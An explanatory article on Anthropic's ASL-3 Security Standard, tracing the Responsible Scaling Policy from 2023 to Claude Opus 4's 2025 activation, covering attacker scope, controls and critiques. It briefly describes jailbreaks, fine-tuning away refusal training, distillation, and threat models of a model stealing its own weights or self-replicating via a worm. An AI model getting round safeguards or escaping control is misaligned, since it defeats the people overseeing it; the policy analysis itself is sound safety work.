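# Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, from the 2023 policy to its activation in May 2025

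## What is the ASL-3 Security Standard, and what is it meant to prevent?

The ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard is a public commitment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, on how well it will protect its more dangerous models from theft. The standard is part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties safety and security measures to what the models can do. Anthropic issued the first version of the policy in September 2023 and first applied the standard on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, was then in force and required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

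### What a thief would gain

A large language model turns text into numbers, then predicts what text should come next through a long series of calculations that combine those numbers with billions of others, called weights. Training sets the weights, at great expense, and they are then stored in files. Anyone with a copy of the files and enough suitable chips can run the model.

Ordinary users of Claude never handle the weights. They send text to servers run by Anthropic or one of its partners and get text back, so Anthropic can intervene at several points. For Claude Opus 4, it installed classifiers, separate models that scan users' messages and Claude's replies and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons. Slower monitoring backs them up. When someone finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets around the safeguards, Anthropic aims to retrain the classifiers against it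 within days to weeks, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report it published alongside the release.

Anthropic's deployment protections don't work on a stolen copy of a model. A thief can run the copy on other hardware, where Anthropic has no logs to check, no account to close, and no way to install patches. When it announced the new protections, Anthropic said that stolen weights could let people use its models "without deployment protections".

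One safeguard, the model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, is part of the weights themselves. But a thief can remove it by fine-tuning the model, which means giving it a short extra round of training on examples the thief chooses. In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2023) judged that refusal training could "almost certainly be fine-tuned away" for less than 1% of what the model had cost to train. The company therefore decided to classify models by their underlying knowledge and abilities, regardless of what they might refuse to do, and kept this approach in later versions. Under version 2.2, Anthropic tests for dangerous abilities on models without harmlessness training, assumes that theft is possible, and leaves a safety margin in case a thief improves the model in the months after the test.

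Anthropic wants to prevent catastrophe, which it defined in 2023 as large-scale devastation caused directly by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It saw two ways a stolen ASL-3 model could lead to catastrophe. The more serious was weaponized misuse, which it considered a significant risk. It also saw a small risk that later improvements would enable the model to survive and spread by itself. Separately, to protect against commercial loss, Anthropic already promised to guard the weights of its 2023 models as core intellectual property, although it did not think that merely possessing those models posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

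### Why security and deployment have separate standards

Anthropic's 2023 policy distinguished deployment risks, which come from using a model, from containment risks, which come from possessing one. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard now addresses the first by guarding against misuse through Anthropic's products and interfaces, whether by customers or by Anthropic's own staff. The ASL-3 Security Standard addresses the second by protecting the model's weights.

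The difference between the Security and Deployment Standards matters most before release. Outsiders can't yet misuse the model through a product, but they could steal its weights as soon as the weights exist. Whether Anthropic may continue training therefore depends on the security measures. Under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic considered the Security Standard sufficient for continued training even if the Deployment Standard was not yet in place.

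A dangerous ability can also require one standard without the other. In version 2.2, the CBRN-3 threshold requires both. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Another threshold, AI R&D-4, requires only the Security Standard. A model reaches it if it can do everything that a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic does. Instead of meeting the Deployment Standard, Anthropic must then write up a case that it has dealt with the risks of models pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

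### The scale, and what moves a model up it

Anthropic modeled the AI Safety Levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which set the precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous biological materials. In the 2023 version, ASL-1 was for systems that obviously pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as one that can give information about bioweapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse if people had access to them, or that showed low-level autonomous capabilities. ASL-2 security was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers, and Anthropic expected ASL-4 security to add protection against theft by states.

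Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison with biosafety is limited. The highest biosafety levels deal with pathogens that already exist, while the upper AI levels were for systems that nobody had built. The company therefore defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and left the rest for later. In 2023 people could speak of "an ASL-3 model", but since version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a level has meant only a set of safeguards.

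Version 2.0 also introduced two terms that the later policy uses. A Capability Threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the current safeguards are no longer enough. Required Safeguards are the standards that Anthropic must then meet. Together they form an if-then rule, which works as follows under version 2.2.

1. Anthropic checks whether a model is notably more capable than the last one it tested thoroughly. That means a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computation) or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques.
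2. If so, it carries out a full assessment. Staff work out how attackers might use the model, test it for the abilities they would need, and try to draw those abilities out with the resources a realistic attacker would have. They also make an informal forecast of how far the results could improve before the next round.
3. If the assessment shows that the model is unlikely to reach any threshold, ASL-2 continues to apply. If Anthropic cannot show this, it must act as though the model had crossed the threshold.
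4. It then brings in the ASL-3 safeguards that the threshold calls for, sets out in a Safeguards Report why they are adequate, and tests the model again to confirm that it does not need ASL-4.

The third step matters most because the stronger safeguards apply whenever Anthropic cannot show that a model is safe enough without them, even if nobody has proved the model dangerous. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but applied the standard because it could not rule out the need. Based on the evidence for the less capable companion model, Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic stayed with ASL-2.

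The policy also covers the case where a model needs ASL-3 security before Anthropic has implemented it. The company may use interim measures that give the same level of assurance, such as storing the weights on a single-purpose isolated network. If it has no adequate interim measure, it must delete the weights, though Anthropic expected that this would rarely be necessary. It may not train any model of equal or greater ability until the standard is in place.

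All of this depends on the tests being able to catch the ability in question. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that such evaluations are fundamentally difficult and that disagreement remained about which threats to model. In its 2025 report, it added that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model gets closer to a threshold. One answer is to apply the protections as a precaution, as Anthropic did for Opus 4, though this sometimes means protecting a model more heavily than necessary.

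### Which attackers count

"Most attackers" is not all attackers, and Anthropic has never claimed that ASL-3 security would stop everyone. At the low end are opportunists, who take whatever they find poorly defended and whom ASL-2 security should already keep out. Version 2.2 then lists the groups that ASL-3 security must withstand:

- hacktivists, criminal hacker groups and organized cybercrime;
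- terrorist organizations;
- corporate espionage teams;
- Anthropic's own employees, although since 14 May 2025 this has meant only those with no access, standing or temporary, to systems that process weights;
- state-sponsored programs that use broad, untargeted techniques.

Two groups of attackers are outside the standard's scope. The first is state-sponsored programs that specifically target Anthropic, whether by recruiting or coercing an insider or by devising a new chain of attacks. The second is a small number of non-state groups, about ten by Anthropic's estimate, that have the resources or backing of a state and can build new attacks using zero-days, software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them.

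So whether a state attacker is in scope depends on its method. A government hacking unit is in scope if it sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies, but out of scope if it spends a year designing an intrusion into Anthropic's network. The 2023 wording differed, and included a promise that even states could not steal the weights without significant expense.

The standard does not cover the strongest attackers because Anthropic expects an ASL-3 model to add little to the harm they can already do, and it commits to confirming this with further testing. This reasoning fits the CBRN-3 threshold well, since a model that explains how to produce a pathogen may greatly help someone with an undergraduate degree, whereas a state weapons program already employs people who know how. A separate threshold, CBRN-4, covers models that would substantially help state programs, and Anthropic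 expected it to require ASL-4.

The argument is weaker if the thief is not the final user. A state could steal the weights and then leak them, sell them or pass them to an armed group it supports, and the model would then reach the people CBRN-3 is about. A gap in the defenses against states could therefore also benefit other groups, though it is hard to judge from outside how likely that is.

### Who decides whether Anthropic has met the standard

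Anthropic wrote the RSP and describes it in the current edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". The company handles legal duties, such as those under California's SB 53, in separate documents.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic's leadership also judges the company's own compliance. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for seeing that the company carries out the policy, make the final decision on whether a model is far enough below the thresholds and whether the safeguards meet the standard. Before going ahead, they must share the decision and the reports behind it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The board must approve those changes, but version 2.2 does not require its approval for a finding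 that the company has met a standard. If the text is ambiguous, the company follows the judgment of one of the same two officers and tries to clarify the wording in the next update.

Anthropic committed to seek input from outside experts, to notify a relevant US government body if a model needs more than ASL-2 protection, and to commission an outside review about once a year. The review covers whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its security is effective.

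Version 2.2 also allows Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so creates a serious risk for the world. The rationale is that Anthropic's models would then add little to the total danger. If it did so, Anthropic would have to publicly acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

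### The versions of the policy

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of the policy's versions and their effective dates. The activation date comes from Crouse (2025), *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*.

| Date | Version or event | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | 1.0 | First version; sets "containment measures" for ASL-3 models |
| 15 October 2024 | 2.0 | Brings in Capability Thresholds and Required Safeguards, and lists the attackers in and out of scope |
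| 31 March 2025 | 2.1 | Adds the CBRN-4 threshold and splits the one for AI research in two |
| 14 May 2025 | 2.2 | Narrows the range of insiders that the Security Standard covers |
| 22 May 2025 | Activation | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under both ASL-3 standards |
| 24 February 2026 | 3.0 | Complete rewrite, with new Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports |

Anthropic has revised version 3.0 four times since. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

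## What did the 2023 policy require?

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to harden its security until non-state attackers were "unlikely to be able to steal model weights" and states could not steal them "without significant expense". It listed measures to achieve this and added a rule about keeping its training methods secret. The measures had to be in place before the company trained an ASL-3 model.

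### How strong the goal was

Anthropic aimed to make theft unlikely for non-state attackers, but only expensive for states and other advanced attackers. A government willing to pay could therefore succeed without Anthropic having broken its commitment. The company put no figure on either goal, so a significant expense could have meant a million dollars or a billion. The appendix that lists the measures described the second goal more loosely, as "some defense against state-level attackers".

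Anthropic narrowed the first half of the goal, on non-state attackers, in a footnote. The footnote included both persistent and opportunistic groups, such as hackers, terrorists and industrial spies, but excluded about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state. It belongs to the passage on dangerous capabilities, though the term it defines also appears in the security goal a page later. Presumably the excluded groups still counted as "advanced threat actors", which would put them under the weaker promise about states, but Anthropic didn't say so.

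The 2023 policy made no exception for Anthropic's own employees, and several of its security measures dealt with them directly. It left the hardest insider cases for later: in an early guess at what ASL-4 would require, Anthropic wanted stealing a model to be prohibitively costly for states, even with help from a significant number of employees and the model itself.

The 2023 policy called these security measures "containment" because it also addressed the risk of a model escaping on its own. Anthropic thought an ASL-3 model was unlikely to overcome even simple measures to stop it from stealing its own weights, so the ASL-3 measures focused on theft by people.

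### The measures

Anthropic set out the measures in an appendix, in eight short paragraphs that it called themes. It worded some items as duties and others as aims.

| Theme | Duties ("must") | Aims ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Tamper-proof infrastructure, through secure builds and enforced signatures; frequent updates and compliance monitoring | A strict inventory of all software components used in development and deployment |
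| Hardware and storage | Centralized, restricted storage of sensitive weights; secure design of cloud networks | Buying from security-minded manufacturers and supply chains |
| Physical security | None | Sweeping premises for intrusions; hardening servers and devices |
| Segmentation | Making employees aware that the company monitors their interactions with weights | Barriers between systems across the whole organization; indirect access to weights through managed interfaces; limits on third-party services; controls that grow with the company |
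| Monitoring | A cap on model queries for each set of credentials; no interactions that could bypass monitoring | Automated and manual checks, such as searches for signs of compromise and blocking of malicious queries |
| Company policy | "Aim to" enforce security through code, with less reliance on people following rules | None |
| People | None | Multi-party controls against insiders; incentives to report risks; devices that run only allowed software |
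| Testing and capacity | A dedicated red team, with access to designs and code, to support testing for insider threats | Penetration testing, experienced staff and substantial funding; honeypots |

The software items guard against an attacker who plants malicious code in software the company will later install. When someone finds a flaw in a component, staff can use an inventory to see which systems contain it. A secure build pipeline assembles programs in a controlled environment and cryptographically signs each one. Servers reject any program whose signature does not match, so an attacker cannot swap in an altered version undetected. Anthropic named two existing specifications to follow: the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), from the US standards agency NIST, and Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA).

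Centralized storage reduces the number of places from which a thief can steal the weights. With managed interfaces, researchers ask a service to run the model and return the results, so they never download a copy. Segmentation limits the damage from a break-in, because an intruder who gets into one system still has to break into the next.

The cap on queries makes it harder to copy a model without stealing its files. Someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model to imitate it, a technique known as distillation. Anthropic had already listed distillation as an attack to watch for at ASL-2.

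Several items deal with insiders, or with outsiders who have taken over an insider's computer. Multi-party controls require an employee to get a colleague's approval before doing something sensitive. Allowlisting lets a laptop run only software the company has approved, so a malicious attachment will not run. The red team is a group of staff who simulate attacks. Honeypots are decoys, such as fake files that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, so any access to them is a sign of possible misuse.

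These requirements were in addition to the ASL-2 measures, which included regular supplier reviews, visitor logs, security training for all staff, access based on job role, disk encryption and strict rules about copying weights on company networks.

### How binding the list was

Of the 22 sentences in the ASL-3 list, nine use "must" and 13 use "should". In technical standards, "must" normally marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Anthropic did not say it was following this convention. It introduced the whole list with "We commit to the following security themes" and called the items requirements.

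The choice of words also looks haphazard. The policy required Anthropic to tell employees that it was monitoring them, but stopping them from downloading the weights or acting alone was only an aim. On a strict reading, Anthropic could have fulfilled every "must" without introducing multi-party controls. The company probably didn't intend this, since it had publicly called such controls necessary two months earlier.

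The list's vagueness is a bigger problem than its verbs. The list gives no number for the query cap, no schedule for sweeping the premises and no size for the red team, so an outsider would often have had no way to check whether Anthropic had complied. For judging compliance, the general goal matters more than the list, but it is no easier to measure.

Under the 2023 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer was to report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust every quarter on how far Anthropic had implemented its commitments, including any deficiencies. The ASL-2 measures included external security reviews, but the policy did not require anyone outside the company to confirm that it had met the ASL-3 goal. The policy mentioned external audits for similar purposes only in its sketch of ASL-4.

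### Keeping the training methods secret

Anthropic separately promised to share its training techniques and hyperparameters only with people who needed to know them. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the size of the model and how strongly each batch of examples changes the weights.

Someone who learned these methods could build a dangerous model without stealing one. They would still need data, chips and money, so the methods are less useful to a small criminal group than finished model weights. But the methods could save a well-funded rival or a state years of experiments, and they are easier to smuggle out than weights because an employee can remember many of them.

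Anthropic wrote "We will" here rather than "should". It said it had started classifying its proprietary data, but that fully compartmentalizing access to code "remains a goal prior to ASL-3".

### The timing rule

Anthropic committed to implementing the containment measures "prior to training ASL-3 models". Nobody can know for certain beforehand whether a training run will produce such a model, so the company tied the deadline to tests. It would test for ASL-3 abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including partway through training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In practice, the measures had to be in place before Anthropic continued training a model whose test results had given a warning.

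The tests were supposed to give that warning early. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model would trigger a test at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. It deliberately made the buffer larger than the interval between tests. A model that only just failed to trigger one test would have about four times as much effective compute by the next, which is still only two-thirds of the dangerous amount.

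If a test triggered and the ASL-3 measures were ready, Anthropic had to activate them before training any further. If they weren't ready, it had to pause training and analyze the risk, with three possible outcomes:

- If the test had been too cautious and the model was not close to ASL-3, Anthropic would design new tests and update the policy before it resumed training.
- If the model was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the containment measures were in place.
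- If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights immediately. The chief executive, the head of information security and others would then decide whether the danger justified deleting them.

In addition to security measures, the 2023 policy required Anthropic to define ASL-4 and prepare tests for its warning signs before first training an ASL-3 model.

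Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to check that its contracts held distribution partners to the same or similar safety measures, including security. The second promise mattered because a thief could otherwise get around Anthropic's defenses by attacking a partner that held a copy of the weights. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two, and it activated the standard 20 months after the policy was published.

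Anthropic could also imagine loosening the restrictions substantially in an emergency, for example if a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. It would do so only in consultation with governments and would make its case in public as far as possible.

### Where the text came from

Much of the policy's security text goes back to July 2023, when Anthropic and several other AI companies agreed to voluntary commitments that the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to people whose jobs required it, run a robust program for detecting insider threats, and keep the weights in an appropriately secure environment.

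Theft of model weights was already a practical concern. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reported that the weights of Meta's first Llama model had leaked in March 2023. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the research institute GovAI, noted that senior US officials, including the head of the National Security Agency, had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal models from leading companies. The government had also begun to brief AI developers on cybersecurity.

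The White House commitments of July applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September, Anthropic copied their security items almost word for word into its policy as part of ASL-2, which applied to the models it already had. ASL-3 built on these requirements. The White House commitments did not mention signed software, honeypots or a second person's approval.

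The requirement for a second person's approval comes from Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (25 July 2023), a post the company linked to in the ASL-3 part of the appendix. In the post, Anthropic called "two-party control" necessary for securing advanced AI and proposed it for all systems involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. Under this design, nobody has standing access to critical systems, and anyone who needs access must ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. Anthropic also recommended SSDF and SLSA, and said it was already implementing both, along with two-party controls.

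The policy was less specific about two-party control than the post. In July, Anthropic had named the systems that two-party control should cover and described how it should work. In September, it wrote only that insider threat programs "should be hardened to require multi-party controls". To find out which systems needed a second person's approval, readers had to follow the policy's link to the post, which Anthropic had written as recommendations for the industry, with no deadline.

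Anthropic developed the other measures in the appendix in consultation with researchers at RAND, a US policy research organization, and the security firm Pattern Labs, who were preparing a report on how to protect model weights. RAND published an interim version in 2023 and the final report, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, in May 2024. The final report defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, co-wrote the interim report and was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members the company introduced in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

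The policy's list of security measures was incomplete because the RAND report was unfinished. In the main part of the policy, Anthropic wrote that the appendix described the "full set" of measures to which it was committing. But in the appendix, it called the list a high-level preview and promised to publish a more comprehensive one, with additional components, after the RAND report came out. It made the same promise for ASL-2. In October 2024, Anthropic followed with a description of planned ASL-3 controls that it labeled non-binding.

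### What readers said in 2023

Anthropic also announced the policy on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety debate such plans. One commenter under *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* welcomed the security commitments but called them "merely aspirational", with no timeline and no clear account of what the company was already doing. Another answered that the timeline was fairly strong, since the measures had to come before any ASL-3 model. Someone replied that Anthropic had written "labs should" rather than "we will", and had not promised to finish every ASL-3 item before scaling up.

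The defender had the stronger argument about the deadline, because the main part of the policy explicitly ties the containment measures to training. The critic's argument about the contents was stronger, since Anthropic worded the list loosely and admitted it was incomplete. A commenter in the same thread also made one of the few checks that an outsider could make at the time. Anthropic's ASL-2 measures included programs such as bug bounties, which pay people who find and report security flaws, and the commenter pointed out that the company didn't have one.

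Another reader thought the goal itself was too low. The reader argued that Anthropic was proposing to develop potentially catastrophic models with "less-than-military-grade cybersecurity", so at least one state would very likely get hold of them. This objection applies however well Anthropic carried out its plan, because the company had promised only to make theft expensive for states, and a state that expects a large military advantage may be willing to pay. Anthropic's implicit answer was that stronger protection against states could wait for ASL-4.

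In October 2023, people began to dispute whether the security measures could ever cause a pause in training. Skeptics described the measures as a checklist that Anthropic could complete whenever it liked, though doing so might be expensive. Defenders agreed that the measures were achievable, but pointed out that training would have to stop if a model reached the threshold before the security was ready.

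Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and was one of the skeptics, created a prediction market on whether the security commitments would make Anthropic stop scaling for a month or more. He and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had defended the policy, were to resolve it by consensus. Early traders put the chance at about 35%, and it later fell to 11%. The market was small and used play money, so these odds are weak evidence of what experts believed.

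The rule could serve its purpose even if a pause was unlikely. Anthropic had modeled its policy on a framework from ARC Evals (later renamed METR), a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A collaborator who helped develop the framework recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that one goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, by having them declare in advance that training a certain kind of model would be unsafe without those safeguards. A company that responded by finishing its security work early would never have to pause.

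## What did the revisions of October 2024 and March 2025 change?

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its list of ASL-3 security measures with a description of the attackers it had to keep out and four criteria for showing that it could. In March 2025, it kept this text but changed which model capabilities would require ASL-3 security and which would require stronger security.

### Versions 1.0 and 2.0 compared

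| Clause | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Non-state attackers "unlikely" to steal weights; states unable to without "significant expense" | "Highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" |
| Attackers in scope | Hackers, terrorists and industrial spies | The same groups in more detail, plus employees (with an exception in a footnote) and state programs using broad, untargeted techniques |
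| Attackers out of scope | About ten non-state groups with a state's resources or backing | About ten such groups able to build new zero-day attacks, plus state programs that target Anthropic |
| States | Theft must be expensive for any state | High protection against untargeted attacks, no promise about targeted ones |
| Controls | Eight themes | Four criteria, with examples of controls that Anthropic expects to use |
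| Secrecy of training methods | Only for staff who need to know | No equivalent commitment |
| Trigger | Access to the model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or the model passes half of a set of autonomy tasks | Anthropic cannot show that the model is far enough below a threshold for weapons or AI research |
| If security is not ready | Pause training; if the model is already past the threshold, lock down the weights and consider deleting them | Use interim measures or, failing that, delete the weights; train nothing as capable until the standard is in place |
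| Grounds for loosening the rules | An extreme emergency, in consultation with governments | A competitor passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards |

Anthropic wrote in its changelog that it had "clarified" which attackers were in and out of scope. That is a fair description for criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but the promise about states changed. Anthropic had previously promised to make theft expensive for every state. It now made a stronger promise about governments' mass campaigns, which it had to resist as well as it resisted criminals, but promised nothing against a state operation aimed at Anthropic itself.

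A government that badly wants a particular model will presumably target the company that has it, so dropping the promise to make theft expensive for states matters more than the added protection against corporate spies. Keeping out corporate spies also makes theft more expensive for states, and it may well have remained expensive in practice. But Anthropic no longer had to ensure that, and the changelog doesn't mention the dropped promise.

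Anthropic left out targeted state attacks because it expected further tests to show that an ASL-3 model adds little to what states can already do. In 2023, it had already expected AI to increase the danger from non-state attackers first, and had left measures against states for higher levels. The rule is coherent, since a model that did help states would need ASL-4. In October 2024, however, Anthropic had not yet written the ASL-4 thresholds it was supposed to compare the model with in these tests.

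### What would trigger the standard

Under version 1.0, a model needed ASL-3 measures if it could complete at least half of a set of tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. One sample task was to write a worm that spreads a language model agent across poorly secured machines. The tasks were meant to show early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help.

In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this trigger into a checkpoint. By the time a model reached it, the company would "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the Security Standard. Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold partly to have something in place while it learned more about the threats. It said it no longer thought these abilities called for ASL-3, but did not give the evidence for that conclusion.

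Version 2.0 also removed the automatic link between hacking ability and ASL-3. The 2023 definition covered any catastrophic misuse, and Anthropic planned to test for cyber threats alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) ones. Version 2.0 set a threshold for CBRN threats but not for cyber threats. Because the same skills could also help defenders, Anthropic instead put destructive cyber operations on a list of abilities that needed investigation and might require stronger safeguards. A model that was dangerous only because of its hacking ability would therefore not have required ASL-3 security unless Anthropic changed the policy.

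Anthropic added a threshold for a model's ability to do AI research. It feared that a model with this ability could speed up AI development so much that the company couldn't assess the new risks in time.

The testing rules became less rigid, which made the deadline for better security depend more on judgment. Anthropic still required testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, but extended the time limit from three months to six. It also dropped the sixfold safety buffer because it judged the science of evaluations too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Informal forecasts and a new power for the Responsible Scaling Officer replaced the buffer. If a model was barely below a threshold, the officer could limit further training until ASL-3 measures were ready.

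### What would happen if security was not ready

Version 2.0 introduced interim measures, which allowed Anthropic to keep a model, and even deploy it, before finishing its ASL-3 work. A commenter on Anthropic's LessWrong announcement of the new policy pointed out that this could continue more or less indefinitely, since the policy set no end date and did not cover the case where the full standard proved unworkable.

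The gap is real but limited, because an interim measure that gives the same assurance as the ASL-3 standard adds no risk, however long it lasts. Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to finish implementing the standard, since it could not train equally capable models in the meantime. The 2023 policy left executives to decide whether to delete a model's weights, but the revised policy required deletion if no interim measure was adequate.

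Anthropic's position on competitors changed more. In a footnote to version 1.0, Anthropic refused to count other companies' language models when measuring how much danger its own model added. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and wrote that a catastrophic risk from other models did not make the same risk acceptable from its own. A year later, it added a clause allowing it to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, which comes close to the reasoning it had rejected.

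In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety commitments, accepted the idea behind the new clause but found its wording too mild. He wanted a company in that position to say plainly that it was taking huge risks and that only the greater danger of inaction could justify them. He suggested that it could, for example, state how many deaths per year it expected to cause.

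### The four criteria

To meet the Security Standard, Anthropic now had to satisfy four criteria and argue in a Safeguards Report that it had done so. Its own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer would judge the argument. This approach was modeled on the safety case, a written argument, common in high-risk industries, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

The first criterion was threat modeling. Anthropic had to work out which attackers it faced, what they would want and how they might get it, and say how it would keep this analysis up to date. Anthropic gave MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of techniques that intruders have used, from the first malicious email to the copying of data, as an example of a suitable tool. A security team can use it to check whether each technique would work against the systems that hold the weights, and what would stop it.

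The second criterion, security frameworks, came closest to the old list. It had five parts:

- **Perimeters and access controls** keep people away from the weights. Anthropic expected to use physical security, encryption and cloud security, and to minimize and monitor access.
- **Lifecycle security** protects the chain of software and hardware used to develop models, so that nobody can slip in a compromised component.
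- **Monitoring** includes searching for vulnerabilities, keeping logs and setting traps for intruders.
- **Resourcing** means spending enough on security. Anthropic expected this to require "roughly 5-10% of employees" in security and security-adjacent work.
- **Existing guidance** includes the RAND report on model weights, advice from US and allied security agencies, and general standards such as SOC 2 and NIST 800-53.

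Anthropic introduced most of the controls with the words "We expect this will include", so it could have left out any one of them and still claimed to meet the criterion. Multi-party control does not appear by name. Anthropic promised to align with existing guidance "where appropriate" but did not commit to any of RAND's five security levels.

The staffing figure is the only number in the criteria, and meeting it required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing. A commenter under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* noted that the company had put the share at around 8% in May 2024, five months before the new policy. The figure still matters somewhat as the company grows, because the security team has to roughly double to keep its share if the workforce doubles. But Anthropic did not define "security-adjacent", so an outsider could not check the count.

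The third criterion, audits, required Anthropic to "develop plans" to audit its security program and share the findings with management. The audits were to include independent checks of the threat model, spot checks on whether controls worked in practice, and regular attacks by outside experts with a record in hacking competitions. These are serious tests, far more specific than anything about audits in the 2023 ASL-3 list. However, the criterion required only plans, not completed audits, and the results could stay inside the company. This fell short of Anthropic's earlier aim, quoted in *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, to have its safety and security measures "validated publicly or by disinterested experts".

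The fourth criterion covered third-party environments, such as the servers of a cloud company that offers Claude to its own customers. Anthropic had to document how its models would meet the other criteria there too. In 2023, it had promised to bind partners by contract to "the same or similar" measures. The new rule applied the same criteria to partners' systems as to Anthropic's own, but required documentation rather than a contract.

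### Why Anthropic gave up the list

In the changelog, Anthropic called the new requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". It wanted to be able to adapt its safeguards as it learned more about the risks and what worked.

The company also cited its experience in the first year. A review had found that Anthropic fell short of the letter of the 2023 policy in four ways. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, changed its autonomy tests without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and run tests in one area that were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track its compliance better. Because all four problems concerned model testing, they support a looser testing schedule but are not evidence that the list of security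 controls had caused any trouble.

### The planned safeguards

On the day version 2.0 took effect, Anthropic also published "non-binding descriptions" of its plans for ASL-3, including 17 security items. These descriptions repeated many of the 2023 measures, some in more detail.

| Measure | Version 1.0 (2023) | Planned safeguards (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| A second person's approval | Multi-party controls in insider threat programs | Multi-party authorization and code review, so that nobody has permanent high-level access to weights |
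| Indirect access to weights | Managed interfaces instead of downloads | Research tools that give no direct access to weights |
| Secrecy of training methods | Only for staff who need to know | Clearance levels and permissions for each role |
| Approved software only | On staff devices | On every staff device, with a strict approval process |
| Software inventory | Strict tracking of all components | The same, with automated scanning |
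| Protection against altered software | Secure builds, with signatures enforced at deployment | Frameworks such as SLSA, and a record of origin for each package |
| Honeypots | Yes | Yes, including fake model weights |
| Physical sweeps | For intrusions | For intruders and hidden surveillance devices, plus simulated break-ins |
| Red team | Dedicated team with ongoing access to designs and code | A range of outside teams, plus in-house security staff with broad expertise |
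| Centralized storage of weights | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Cap on queries per set of credentials | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Telling staff that the company monitors their use of weights | Yes | Not mentioned, though staff would learn about insider risk |
| Keeping third-party services away from weights | Yes | Not mentioned |

The plans also added measures to audit Anthropic's cloud settings regularly, have its security team review infrastructure changes, and cut off devices missing critical updates until someone patched them. A council sponsored by senior executives would oversee the whole program.

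The missing query cap is hard to explain. It had been a defense against distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. In version 2.0, Anthropic removed distillation from its ASL-2 commitments because models at that level were not dangerous enough for it to matter, but wrote that it "remains a concern for more capable models". ASL-3 is for those more capable models, yet neither the new Security Standard nor the list of plans mentions distillation. Anthropic may have meant to address distillation elsewhere, for instance by monitoring how customers used its products.

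Anthropic had still not published the fuller list of "implemented ASL-3 security measures" that it had promised in 2023. A commenter under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* complained that the list had never appeared, and a later comment pointed to the page with the plans and praised it.

Anthropic partly kept its promise with the October list, which came out after the RAND report, gave more detail than the original and added new components. But the promise was about measures Anthropic had implemented, and the list described what it planned to do. Anthropic wrote that many of the measures were already in place but did not say which. The 2023 themes had also been commitments, while Anthropic could drop anything on the new list without breaking its policy. The list was not fully "more comprehensive" either, because it left out several of the old measures.

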